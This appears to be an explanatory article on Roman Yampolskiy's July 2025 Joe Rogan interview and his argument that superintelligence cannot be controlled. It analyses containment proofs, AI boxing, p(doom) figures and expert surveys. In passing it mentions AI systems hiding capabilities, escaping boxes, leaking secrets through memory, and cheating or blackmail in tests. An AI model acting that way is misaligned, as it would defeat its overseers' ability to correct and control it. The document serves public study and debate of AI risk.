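# Roman Yampolskiy on The Joe Rogan Experience #2345 (July 2025): the claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled

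## What was the episode, and how was it received?

Episode 2345 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the American comedian's podcast, is an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy works on AI safety and argues that people will never be able to keep lasting control of an AI much smarter than they are. The episode came out on 3 July 2025 and runs for 134 minutes, according to TheTVDB's *#2345* (2025). Yampolskiy defended his thesis in the interview, accepted Rogan's figure of 99.9 percent as his own estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, and said he would be surprised if the world were real and not a simulation.

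Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. There is no agreed test for it, and Yampolskiy told Rogan that a computer scientist from the 1970s, shown the systems of 2025, would say AGI had already arrived. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans in every domain. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and a suffering risk is a risk of outcomes so painful that those living through them would rather be dead. Yampolskiy described these two risks more bluntly on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, saying that in one "everyone's dead" and in the other "everyone wishes they were dead" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*).

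### The guest

Yampolskiy, who is from Riga, Latvia, earned a doctorate in computer science at the University at Buffalo in 2008. His thesis was on detecting intruders in computer systems through behavioural biometrics, which distinguishes people by how they act rather than by a password or fingerprint. He joined the University of Louisville the same year and founded a cybersecurity laboratory there.

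Yampolskiy briefly told Rogan how he came to work on superintelligence. His early work was in security for online casinos, keeping out bots, which are programs that play in place of a person. The bots kept getting better, and he concluded that they would eventually beat people at poker and elsewhere online. He then began to think about the same problem with more capable AI. He dated his work on AI safety to about 2012, although he had used the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication and has a fair claim to have coined it.

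At that stage he thought the problem could be solved and that he could help solve it. He called for research into "boxing", which means running an AI in a sealed environment with limited inputs and outputs to study it safely. In 2018 he and Michaël Trazzi proposed "artificial stupidity", which means deliberately building weaknesses into an AI, for example by denying it access to its own source code. Both ideas came up on Rogan's show, but by then Yampolskiy had less confidence in boxing. He said it can delay an AI's escape, but a clever enough system will eventually get out.

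He said the work itself changed his mind. Each part of the problem he looked at seemed unsolvable, and when he looked closer he found more unsolvable problems. He compared it to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every magnification. In March 2023 he signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and in 2024 he published the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. The show's description of the episode misprints "Unexplainable" as "Unexplained", and listings elsewhere have copied the mistake, though Rogan read the title out correctly. In 2025 he and Soenke Ziesche published *Considerations on the AI Endgame*.

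Rogan asked how other researchers had received this work. Yampolskiy said that the reviews are good, that nobody has published a paper showing him wrong, and that hardly anybody engages with it. He added that when he reduces his thesis to the claim that no one can guarantee a piece of software is safe, colleagues tell him everyone already knew that. No other researcher was present to confirm or dispute his account.

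### Why Rogan invited him

Rogan says he started the podcast for fun, after a television career he had not planned, and by 2025 he was turning down interviews with world leaders. AI is one of his regular subjects. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* notes that he brings it up with Elon Musk, academics and cage fighters.

In the last minute of the recording, Rogan recommended the Fridman interview to his listeners and said he had invited Yampolskiy because it had badly scared him. He had been hearing such warnings while people with money in AI companies kept telling him that the technology would be good for humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen had told him that the warnings were fear-mongering. Rogan no longer found such people convincing. Early in the episode, he said he did not think they believed their own claims that they could control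 a superintelligence.

Rogan had already voiced worry about AI in episode 2331, released in June 2025, when he spent about twelve minutes on AI safety. Michael_2358 (2025), in *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described him as "astonished and appalled" by a provision in a bill before Congress that would outlaw the regulation of AI for ten years. Michael_2358 found this notable because Rogan has a large audience and political influence, and because he had seemed to agree with Andreessen on the subject not long before.

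### The conversation

The most complete written record of the episode is Speak's *#2345*, an unedited transcript generated by a transcription company's software. It is badly garbled in places, with "P(doom)" rendered as "PDO" and the year 2045 as "02/1945". Gizmodo printed some of the same passages in a cleaner form, but the two versions do not always match. In Speak's transcript, Yampolskiy says that AI leaders put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent, while Gizmodo has "20 to 30 percent". Exact wordings from the episode, particularly numbers, therefore deserve some caution.

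The first half hour was about control and extinction. Rogan brought up the 99.9 percent figure in the second minute, and Yampolskiy answered that it is "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely". They then discussed whether an AI might hide how capable it is, people's growing dependence on software, and the race between companies and between countries. Yampolskiy said that if a laboratory offered him 100 million dollars to be its safety director, he would probably take the job, and that this would be the wrong decision. Asked how an AI would kill everyone, he mentioned nuclear war and engineered organisms, but said that something far smarter than he is would find a method he cannot foresee. He compared humans to squirrels, saying "No group of squirrels can figure out how to control us".

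Shortly after the twenty-minute mark, Rogan asked Yampolskiy what he sees when he lies awake. Yampolskiy listed the possible harms, starting with the most immediate, which he calls ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for what makes a life worth living. Machines would take over people's work, and people would lose their sense of purpose with it. He complained that everyone discusses unconditional basic income but nobody discusses unconditional basic meaning. He then moved on to extinction and finally to suffering, which he illustrated with a medical example. Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by disconnecting half of the brain and leaving it in place, and he likened the disconnected half to a prisoner in permanent solitary confinement.

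From 0:36 to about 1:05 (in hours and minutes), the two men discussed whether the world is a simulation, which Yampolskiy believes and Rogan resisted. The conversation wandered for the next half hour, covering Sam Altman of OpenAI, intelligence tests, Warren Buffett's diet, life extension, lottery winners and the burdens of fame. Yampolskiy recalled a recent appearance on a Russian-language podcast after which, by his estimate, 95 percent of the comments were hostile, many of them about his beard. He also named two groups that campaign against the AI companies, Pause AI and Stop AI, and doubted whether aggressive tactics help them, because he thinks badly of protesters who block roads. He thought they might get further by lobbying politicians.

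At about 1:34, the conversation turned to brain implants. Rogan feared that people will survive only by merging with machines. Yampolskiy asked what a human being would have to offer a superintelligence in such a merger, and suggested that the person would disappear into it. Rogan agreed. Yampolskiy said he would probably wear a removable device that improved his memory, but he objected to a direct connection to the brain, which a hacker could use to cause pain and a government could use to read thoughts. He fully supports AI built as a narrow tool, to cure cancer for instance, but thinks nobody should build general superintelligence.

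Rogan and Yampolskiy discussed AI systems that had cheated or resorted to blackmail in tests, and Yampolskiy's collection of AI accidents, which he finds funny. Just before the two-hour mark, Rogan brought up a television report about a man who had proposed marriage to a chatbot. Yampolskiy said such companions are superstimuli that do for social life what artificial sweeteners do for taste, and that a real partner cannot compete with something built around one person's background and interests. Rogan added that an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity would not need violence if people stopped having children.

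The last eight minutes are about remedies. Yampolskiy said that it is not too late while people are still in charge. He placed some hope in the self-interest of the heads of the large laboratories, who are young and very rich and could enjoy their wealth for another forty years if they agreed to slow down. He also favoured laws, limits on computing power, and letters to politicians. When Rogan raised the standard objection about China, Yampolskiy said he thought the government there understands the technology well enough to slow down too, provided it does not feel threatened. He ended by proposing a large cash prize for a working method of controlling superintelligence. If nobody claimed it, that would suggest that nobody has such a method, though he admitted that judging the entries would be hard.

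### Reactions in 2025

Rogan's reaction is the best documented. About twenty minutes into the recording, he protested that Yampolskiy was already frightening him and that they might as well stop there. He said he had tried hard to listen to the optimists, but the comfort never lasted. Just after two hours, he said he had wondered beforehand whether the conversation would leave him hopeful, and it had not. He compared humanity to someone riding a wave toward rocks, able to see them but unable to do much about them.

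Rogan's vivid response is weak evidence of how persuasive the case would be to a doubter, because he mostly agreed with Yampolskiy about control. He pushed back at length on the simulation, but he presented the optimists' view of control only at second hand. No AI researcher was there to dispute Yampolskiy's reasoning.

The episode received little press coverage, and Gizmodo's article is the most substantial piece. It introduced Yampolskiy as "no casual alarmist" and concluded that optimists and pessimists about AI often agree that "we don't know what we're building". It added that the possibility that AI is already deceiving people should worry even those who doubt that it will kill everyone. The article quotes no other expert and does not test any of the claims. Every remark it reproduces comes from the first sixteen minutes of the conversation, so it leaves out the later discussion of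 the simulation.

Gizmodo's article also made Yampolskiy sound surer than he was about the point its verdict relies on. According to the subheading, he told Rogan that AI might already be hiding its real capabilities, but in the fuller record he attributed that view to "some people". Gizmodo left out an exchange from moments earlier, when Rogan wondered whether a sentient AI might be spreading confusion online for its own benefit. Yampolskiy answered that he did not think AI was capable of such strategic planning yet, though it would get there. The article also says that industry leaders "quietly believe" there is a substantial chance of extinction, but Yampolskiy's complaint, quoted a few lines later, was that they had said so on the record.

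The 151 reader comments on Gizmodo's page are a sign of interest among the wider audience, but they don't show whether readers were convinced.

### What the two men said later

Yampolskiy has continued to take his message to large general audiences. In June 2026 he gave an interview to VladTV, a site that covers hip-hop and celebrity news, which published it as *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* with the 99.9 percent figure in the headline. His proposed remedy has also become more definite. On Rogan's show he had asked everyone to slow down and welcomed almost any measure that might keep superintelligence from being built. By September 2026 he was telling another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), that "a pause is not enough" and that a ban must be permanent.

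Rogan later expressed both hope and alarm about AI. In *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, Scribner (2026) reported for Axios on 17 September that Rogan's "crazy hope" was for AI to become capable of taking over the work of government. Less than two weeks later, the celebrity-news site RadarOnline published West's (2026) *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, in which Rogan's message was "We're in trouble". He had already expressed both feelings in July 2025. Along with his dread, he told Yampolskiy that he hoped a superintelligence would be free of human ego and greed, and suggested drafting clever, benevolent people into politics because the volunteers are so bad. He was also worried about AI before Yampolskiy came on the show, so there is no good reason to credit the episode with what he said a year later.

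## Why does Yampolskiy say superintelligence cannot be controlled, and does the argument work?

Yampolskiy starts from a claim that most of his colleagues accept, that nobody can guarantee a piece of software is safe. He reaches a much stronger conclusion, that the control problem, the question of how people can stay safely in charge of something smarter than they are, has no complete solution. He gave Rogan the steps in between out of order over about two hours, but readers can piece them together from Speak's transcript.

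### The spoken argument

Yampolskiy also asks for perfect safety all the time, because if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the fault. Ordinary computer security does not try to meet that standard. When a thief steals a credit card number, for example, the bank issues a new card.

The safeguard would also have to work on systems that do not exist yet, because Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to build a more capable successor, which would build another, and so on without end. It would have to handle all of them without ever making a mistake, and leave people able to undo whatever they dislike. Rogan suggested that only a superintelligence could create such a safeguard. Yampolskiy agreed and called it a catch-22, since a trustworthy AI could help to build another one, but people would need a trustworthy AI to begin with. He called the plans he hears from AI developers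 "insane." He said developers ask for more money and time, hope that AI will solve the problem for them, or intend to work it out when they get there.

Yampolskiy thinks the gap between AI capability and safety is widening. Capability keeps improving as companies add data and computing power, and he knows of no similar relationship for safety. He said that a billion dollars does not buy a billion dollars' worth of safety, and guessed that safety grows linearly or stays constant. He offered no measurements, so this step of the argument is a judgement.

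He next drew an analogy to chess, where someone playing a much stronger program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. Similarly, a person who asks a superintelligence to cure cancer can expect it to succeed without knowing how, and killing everyone who has cancer would satisfy the request as worded. He made the same point by comparing people to squirrels, which could not control humans even if someone gave them more acorns.

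One objection to the squirrel comparison is that people make AI, whereas squirrels did not make humans. Yampolskiy answered that engineers no longer design these systems in the usual sense. For the field's first fifty years, researchers wrote the decision rules themselves. Now they give a model data and as much computing power as they can buy, then spend months finding out what it can do. He compared this to growing an alien plant and seeing what fruit it bears.

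He also doubts that any values people instil in an AI would last. Game-playing programs became stronger when they taught themselves from scratch instead of learning from human games, and he expects a general AI to discard human bias in the same way. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because those programs discarded human ideas about how to win but kept the goal of winning, which their programmers had set.

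### One mistake in a billion

Yampolskiy used a calculation to show Rogan why nearly perfect safety is not enough. He said that if an AI makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong, "you are screwed" within ten minutes.

Such a system makes one mistake a minute on average, or ten in ten minutes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making none in ten minutes is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power 10¹⁰, which is very close to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 percent.

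The calculation treats every mistake as fatal, though. If only one mistake in a trillion were irrecoverable and people could repair the rest, the chance of disaster over a century would be about 0.005 percent. The AI would make about 53 million mistakes in that time, one for each minute, and 53 million divided by a trillion is roughly 0.005 percent. With the same error rate, treating every mistake as fatal gave a 0.005 percent chance of surviving just ten minutes. If one mistake in a million were irrecoverable, people could expect a disaster about every two years. The result depends almost entirely on this fraction, which nobody knows.

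The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful too. A software fault usually causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return, so failures tend to cluster. An AI working against its operators would be worse than a random process, because it would look for a failure they could not repair.

Yampolskiy said on the show that people cannot control superintelligence "indefinitely", and over unlimited time, a constant risk does make disaster almost certain. At 0.005 percent a century, the chance of disaster would reach one half after about 1.4 million years. If the risk started at that level and halved every century, the total chance over all of the future would stay near 0.01 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether the risk rises or falls as AI becomes more capable. Yampolskiy expects it to rise because he thinks safety does not keep up, but this arithmetic cannot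 show whether he is right.

### The written argument

Yampolskiy (2020) made the case at length in *On Controllability of AI*. He collected dozens of published definitions of the control problem and condensed them into the question of how people can remain safely in control of an intelligence greater than their own and still benefit from it. Under this definition, a solution must provide both safety and control, and in much of the paper he argues that more of one means less of the other.

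Yampolskiy distinguished four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

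Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control borrows from the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". In the proof, an owner gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. Either way, it isn't doing what its owner said. The logic is sound, but it proves only that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. A car that ignored this one command but stopped whenever its passenger asked would still be controllable enough for any passenger.

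Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is an argument, not a proof. He criticizes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would be a different group with different values, so an AI serving them would not be serving anyone alive now. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must by definition have values different from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use. That does not follow, because a doctor can share a patient's goal of getting well and still be useful by knowing more medicine.

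His comparison with babies is better. Parents are far more capable than their babies, want what is good for them and usually keep them safe, but the babies are not in charge. People under a kind superintelligence might be in the same position. By Yampolskiy's definition, this is a failure of control even if everyone is thriving, though some people would surely accept the arrangement.

Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He describes them as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He concedes that a system that gave up some capability in return for more control could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He said nothing so mild about superintelligence on Rogan's podcast. In the paper, he set out to prove that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", and a great deal of useful control could exist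 without that certainty.

The point about chess also has a written proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But an engineer can often rule out a kind of behaviour without predicting each decision. For example, a programmer can make sure that a chess program plays only legal moves, even though they cannot foresee which moves it will choose.

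Yampolskiy also limited his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and left easier cases for later work. He reasoned that a solution to the hardest version would cover the simpler ones. But showing that nobody can control the hardest system does not show that weaker ones are uncontrollable, and he himself calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable. He argues that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. Yet he told Rogan that people should not build general superintelligence, and that advice makes sense only if they can choose not to.

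The rest of his evidence comes from impossibility results in other fields. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Yampolskiy concludes that if the control problem had a solution, several established results would be wrong. That follows only if control has to be perfect. Countries still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem, and most losers accept the resulting governments.

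### Rice's theorem

The most relevant result from computer science is about testing programs. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result by showing that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

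*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It supposes that there is a perfect harm checker, a program that reads any other program and its input and determines whether running it will hurt people. It then describes a test program that runs some other program in isolation and does something harmful if that program ever stops. The test program is therefore harmful exactly when the other program stops, so a perfect harm checker could determine which programs stop. Turing had proved that no program can do this, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

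To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Checking it would then mean checking every possible program. They also concluded from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because being superintelligent is itself a non-trivial property.

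Under the proof's strict definition of containment, a system must be stopped when there is reason to predict harm and allowed to act otherwise. The proof rules out a checker that is always right, but not a cautious one that blocks everything it cannot certify as safe. Such a checker would sometimes block harmless actions, and how much useful work it would allow is an open question.

### Proofs about one chosen program

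Press coverage of the 2021 publication led researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to write *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. Rice showed that no single test works for all programs, but an engineer needs to know about one particular program. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no procedure that settles every mathematical statement.

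In their reply, the Cambridge researchers also disputed the assumption that a superintelligent AI must be able to run any program. They argued that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary code, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, yet nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The researchers did not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict. They wrote that complex programs can have unintended consequences and called this a great potential source of risk.

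Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turned this objection into a design method. They agreed that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment, meaning whether it does what its makers intend. They proposed instead building systems only from parts and operations already proved safe, and making sure that the whole system always halts. Most neural networks do a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so they always finish. A second program, which Melo and colleagues call a judge, can then check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one.

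Melo and colleagues' own account shows that this is far from a solution. An AI agent is typically a model running in a loop, where each output leads to another step, and the loop may never end. A hard limit on the number of steps would fix that, but checking every possible input could still take an impractical amount of time. Above all, somebody has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues leave open how to put human values into a program that answers yes or no.

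Fox (2024) made a more technical objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on which outputs a machine gives for which inputs, and Fox thinks containment depends on more than that. For example, a machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a safe machine, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. If containment includes preventing such leaks, Rice's theorem does not apply, and whether a general test for containment exists remains an open question.

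This helps the optimists less than the reply from Cambridge does. The harm-checker proof relies directly on the halting problem, not Rice's theorem, so it still holds for harm as Alfonseca and colleagues defined it. Fox also expects containment to turn out undecidable, partly because of experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked a human gatekeeper into releasing it in three out of five attempts.

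Yampolskiy had anticipated the main reply in 2020. He noted that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, and he granted that safety researchers are "theoretically" right to say they can design a particular AI instead. But he thought they probably wouldn't be the ones to build it. A leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people at the time, and its safety workshop drew 100 at most. Even counting each safety researcher as ten times as productive as the others, he estimated about a 9 percent chance that the first AGI would be designed for safety from the start, and a 91 percent chance that it would be what he called an arbitrary AI.

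Workshop attendance is a poor guide to what companies will build. A system made without safety in mind is also not arbitrary in Rice's sense, since its makers still choose its structure and training. Yampolskiy's remark to Rogan about growing models is better evidence, because developers do not assemble today's large models from parts with proven behaviour. A method that works only for systems assembled that way does not yet apply to these models.

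The other obstacle is deciding what to prove. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling, and CSER points to an operating system that engineers have proved correct. In both cases, people can specify correct behaviour. No comparable specification exists for "does not harm humanity", and Yampolskiy stresses that people disagree sharply about what is good for them. Verification can usefully protect the software around a model, such as the program that limits its access to other computers. But a proof that this software contains no errors would not show what goals or behaviour the model has learned.

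### "Prove me wrong"

Yampolskiy said that nobody has published a refutation, and he challenged other researchers to produce a proof, a patent or a paper in *Nature* showing that the problem is solvable. He said that computer scientists usually begin by asking whether a problem has a solution, and that apart from his own work nobody has done this for AI control.

All three replies above were circulating before the interview. They respond mainly to Alfonseca and colleagues, but they dispute reasoning that Yampolskiy also uses. Melo and colleagues cite a survey of impossibility results that he co-wrote, then draw a more hopeful conclusion. None of the replies offers the working method for controlling a superintelligence that he asks for, but an objection to his argument only has to show that the conclusion does not follow.

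He also puts the burden of proof on those who believe AI is controllable. In the 2020 paper he wrote that they must answer his proof, the results from other fields, the record of AI failures, and the danger of deliberate misuse. He considers misuse especially hard to answer. He argues that if malicious people cannot control an AI, nobody else can use it freely either. But locks and passwords already let some people control a machine while keeping others out, though imperfectly.

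Yampolskiy quotes some of the best objections at length in the same paper. Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, and "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He thought it more likely that a solution exists but nobody will find it in time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observes that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out within about ten years to be either solvable or provably impossible, so early failure is little evidence of whether this one can be solved. Yampolskiy found no rigorous proof that control is possible or that it is impossible, and wrote the paper to supply a proof of impossibility.

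The burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who says control is impossible has to prove it, and Yampolskiy's proofs show only that perfect control and perfect checking of arbitrary programs are impossible. Someone who wants to build a superintelligence has to give other people good evidence that it will be safe, whether or not control is possible in principle. That second requirement is enough to support his call to stop building. On the show, he defended the much stronger claim that control is impossible, and compared safety researchers to people who try to build a perpetual motion machine by improving the batteries and thickening the wires. But a well-tested physical law rules out perpetual motion, and nothing comparable rules out a superintelligence that people can control well enough.

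At the end of the interview, Yampolskiy proposed a cash prize as a public test of whether superintelligence can be controlled. He modelled it on Bitcoin, where anyone who broke the security could take about a trillion dollars, and nobody has. For AI, he suggested that a winning method should appear in a top journal, pass peer review and satisfy about thirty leading experts. A successful attack on Bitcoin would be obvious as soon as the money moved, whereas the experts would have to judge a control method before there was a superintelligence to test it on. If nobody won the prize, that would not show whether the problem was impossible or just unsolved.

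## What does the 99.9 percent figure mean, and how well is it supported?

Rogan said "99.9" on the show, and Yampolskiy accepted the number and restated it as a claim about control. It therefore mostly measures how sure Yampolskiy is that the control problem has no solution. He did not derive it from data or a forecasting model.

### Where the number comes from

The figure is approximate and varies between sources. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2024 social media post by Yampolskiy that put it at 99 percent. Fridman introduced him that year with "99.99 and many more nines". Near the end of his interview with Yampolskiy, Rogan asked about the 0.0001 percent chance of escape, although the 99.9 percent he had started with left 0.1 percent, a thousand times as much. Yampolskiy didn't correct him, and said that the remainder is the chance that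 his proofs are wrong.

The period the figure covers also varies. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligence will destroy civilization, Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that this amounted to asking whether people could write the most complex software ever without a bug on the first try and keep it bug-free for a century or more. With Rogan he set no time limit and spoke only of controlling superintelligence "indefinitely", which is much harder than controlling it for a century.

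The figure is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, a condition that headlines usually omit. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that he sees no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and that the only way to win the game is not to play. Someone who accepted his figure but thought there was an even chance that nobody would ever build one should put the overall risk at about 50 percent.

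If the remainder is the chance of a mistake in his proofs, Yampolskiy is allowing at most one chance in a thousand that a long and mostly informal argument is wrong. Even that much confidence in the proofs would not justify the 99.9 percent figure, because the proofs are about control and the figure is about survival. Leaving aside disasters that happen while people are still in control, the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists is the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance that losing control leads to extinction. Both have to be at least 99.9 percent for the product to reach 99.9 percent. If losing control is 99.9 percent likely and kills everyone half the time, the chance of extinction is about 50 percent.

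### From losing control to dying out

Yampolskiy separates the two outcomes. He told Rogan that people could lose control "and be quite happy", like animals in a very good zoo, safe and well fed but with no say in anything. In the 2020 paper, he wrote that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the superintelligence decides everything.

Some people would still call the zoo an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently lost its prospects. A very high number is easier to defend under that definition. But Rogan brought up 99.9 percent in reply to a remark about the chance "that humanity dies", and most listeners would have understood it as the chance of extinction.

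Yampolskiy gave Rogan several reasons to expect something worse than a zoo. One was that a superintelligence might see people as dangerous because they could switch it off or build a competitor. But he concluded from this only that it would restrict what people can do, which falls well short of killing them. When Rogan suggested that it might leave people to a subsistence life, in which they would pose no threat, Yampolskiy said he could not rule this out. Yet a 99.9 percent chance of extinction leaves at most a 0.1 percent chance of that outcome.

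He later added that the first superintelligence would also face the control problem, because a smarter successor might not share its values, and that it might try to stop other AIs from being created. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation of an endless series of increasingly capable successors.

He also worries that a superintelligence could destroy humanity out of indifference. People who build a house on an ant colony destroy the colony because they want the land, not because they hate ants. A superintelligence might likewise heat the planet, cool it to run its servers, or turn it into fuel. The comparison supports the idea that a powerful agent can kill without malice. It is weaker support for extinction, since builders have destroyed many colonies and ants are still common. Yampolskiy's point about scale is stronger, because an agent that changed the whole planet's temperature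 would leave people nowhere to retreat to.

Yampolskiy distinguished terminal goals from instrumental ones. An agent pursues terminal goals for their own sake, and they could be as arbitrary as collecting stamps. Instrumental goals, such as resources, self-protection and control, help with almost anything, so he expects any sufficiently clever agent to seek them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks people's arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes 14 versions of this argument to 12 speakers. In its usual form, the argument is that most possible goals have no place for humans, so a capable AI pursuing one of them displaces humanity.

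The step about most possible goals is the doubtful one. Developers do not pick goals at random, and they train today's models on enormous amounts of human writing, which may help the models understand what people want. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and Yampolskiy expects an advanced AI to discard any human preferences its makers instilled. He and Rogan also discussed the hope, apparently Elon Musk's (the transcript garbles the name), that a superintelligence would keep people around because they carry useful information, and Yampolskiy replied that it could preserve a few samples.

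His last reason is that malicious users, such as psychopaths and doomsday cults, might give an AI their own goals. He immediately acknowledged that this assumes such users could control the AI, and he doesn't think they could. The danger is more plausible with weaker systems that still follow orders.

Throughout this part of the interview, Yampolskiy said that he cannot predict what a superintelligence would do and is "just looking at worst case scenarios". As he pointed out, engineers have good reason to study the worst case, because a good lock has to stop determined burglars as well as lazy ones. But studying the worst case shows only that an outcome is possible, which is not enough to support a probability of 99.9 percent. Nobody can be nearly certain that a superintelligence will kill everyone if its behaviour is unpredictable.

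Other assessments are less certain that losing control of AI would lead to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic, and that researchers have described how it could lead to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It compares the situation to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover by misaligned AI to kill a large fraction of humanity, but writes that literal extinction "seems unlikely". He calls the subject very speculative, and adds that whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 percent chance of causing extinction probably shouldn't change what people do.

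*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Her finding counts against Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent figure and equally against an estimate of zero.

### What other experts think

Yampolskiy was careless when he cited other experts to support his case. He told Rogan that the leaders of AI companies are all "on record as saying this is gonna kill us", with estimates of around 30 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a second-hand list of published estimates, in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic is at 10 to 25 percent and Musk is at 10 to 30, so 30 percent is only the top of Musk's range. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, is below 0.01 percent. At the other end, Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, is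 above 80 percent, Yudkowsky is above 95, and Yampolskiy's own estimate is the highest on the list.

Some people who have worked at the leading laboratories have since given higher numbers. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time frame. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These numbers are hard to compare because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and people mean different things by "doom".

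Yampolskiy also said that surveys of machine-learning experts "right now" give 30 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey published by then, does not report that figure. It collected answers in the autumn of 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. It put three versions of the extinction question to different groups. Each version covered both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a future in which humans survive like animals in a zoo might well count.

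| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

No median or mean comes near 30 percent. The closest match is the upper end of the answers about control. The middle half of those answers spanned 29 percentage points, so the most worried quarter of respondents gave at least 29 percent. Yampolskiy's number is therefore a fair description of where that quarter begins, but not of the typical expert's answer. He could accurately have said that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

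The same table shows how rough these estimates are. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the group that answered the narrower question gave the higher median. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked.

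The survey is also old by the standards of the field. AI Impacts, which ran it, lists a 2024 round in its *FAQ*, with results still to come. Newer studies differ in whom they reached and what they measured, and none asked exactly the same question.

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10 percent of those he emailed. He has a University of Louisville address and took his classification of objections to AI safety from Yampolskiy. He did not report anyone's p(doom). About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent also agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AIs with different final goals will seek similar intermediate ones.

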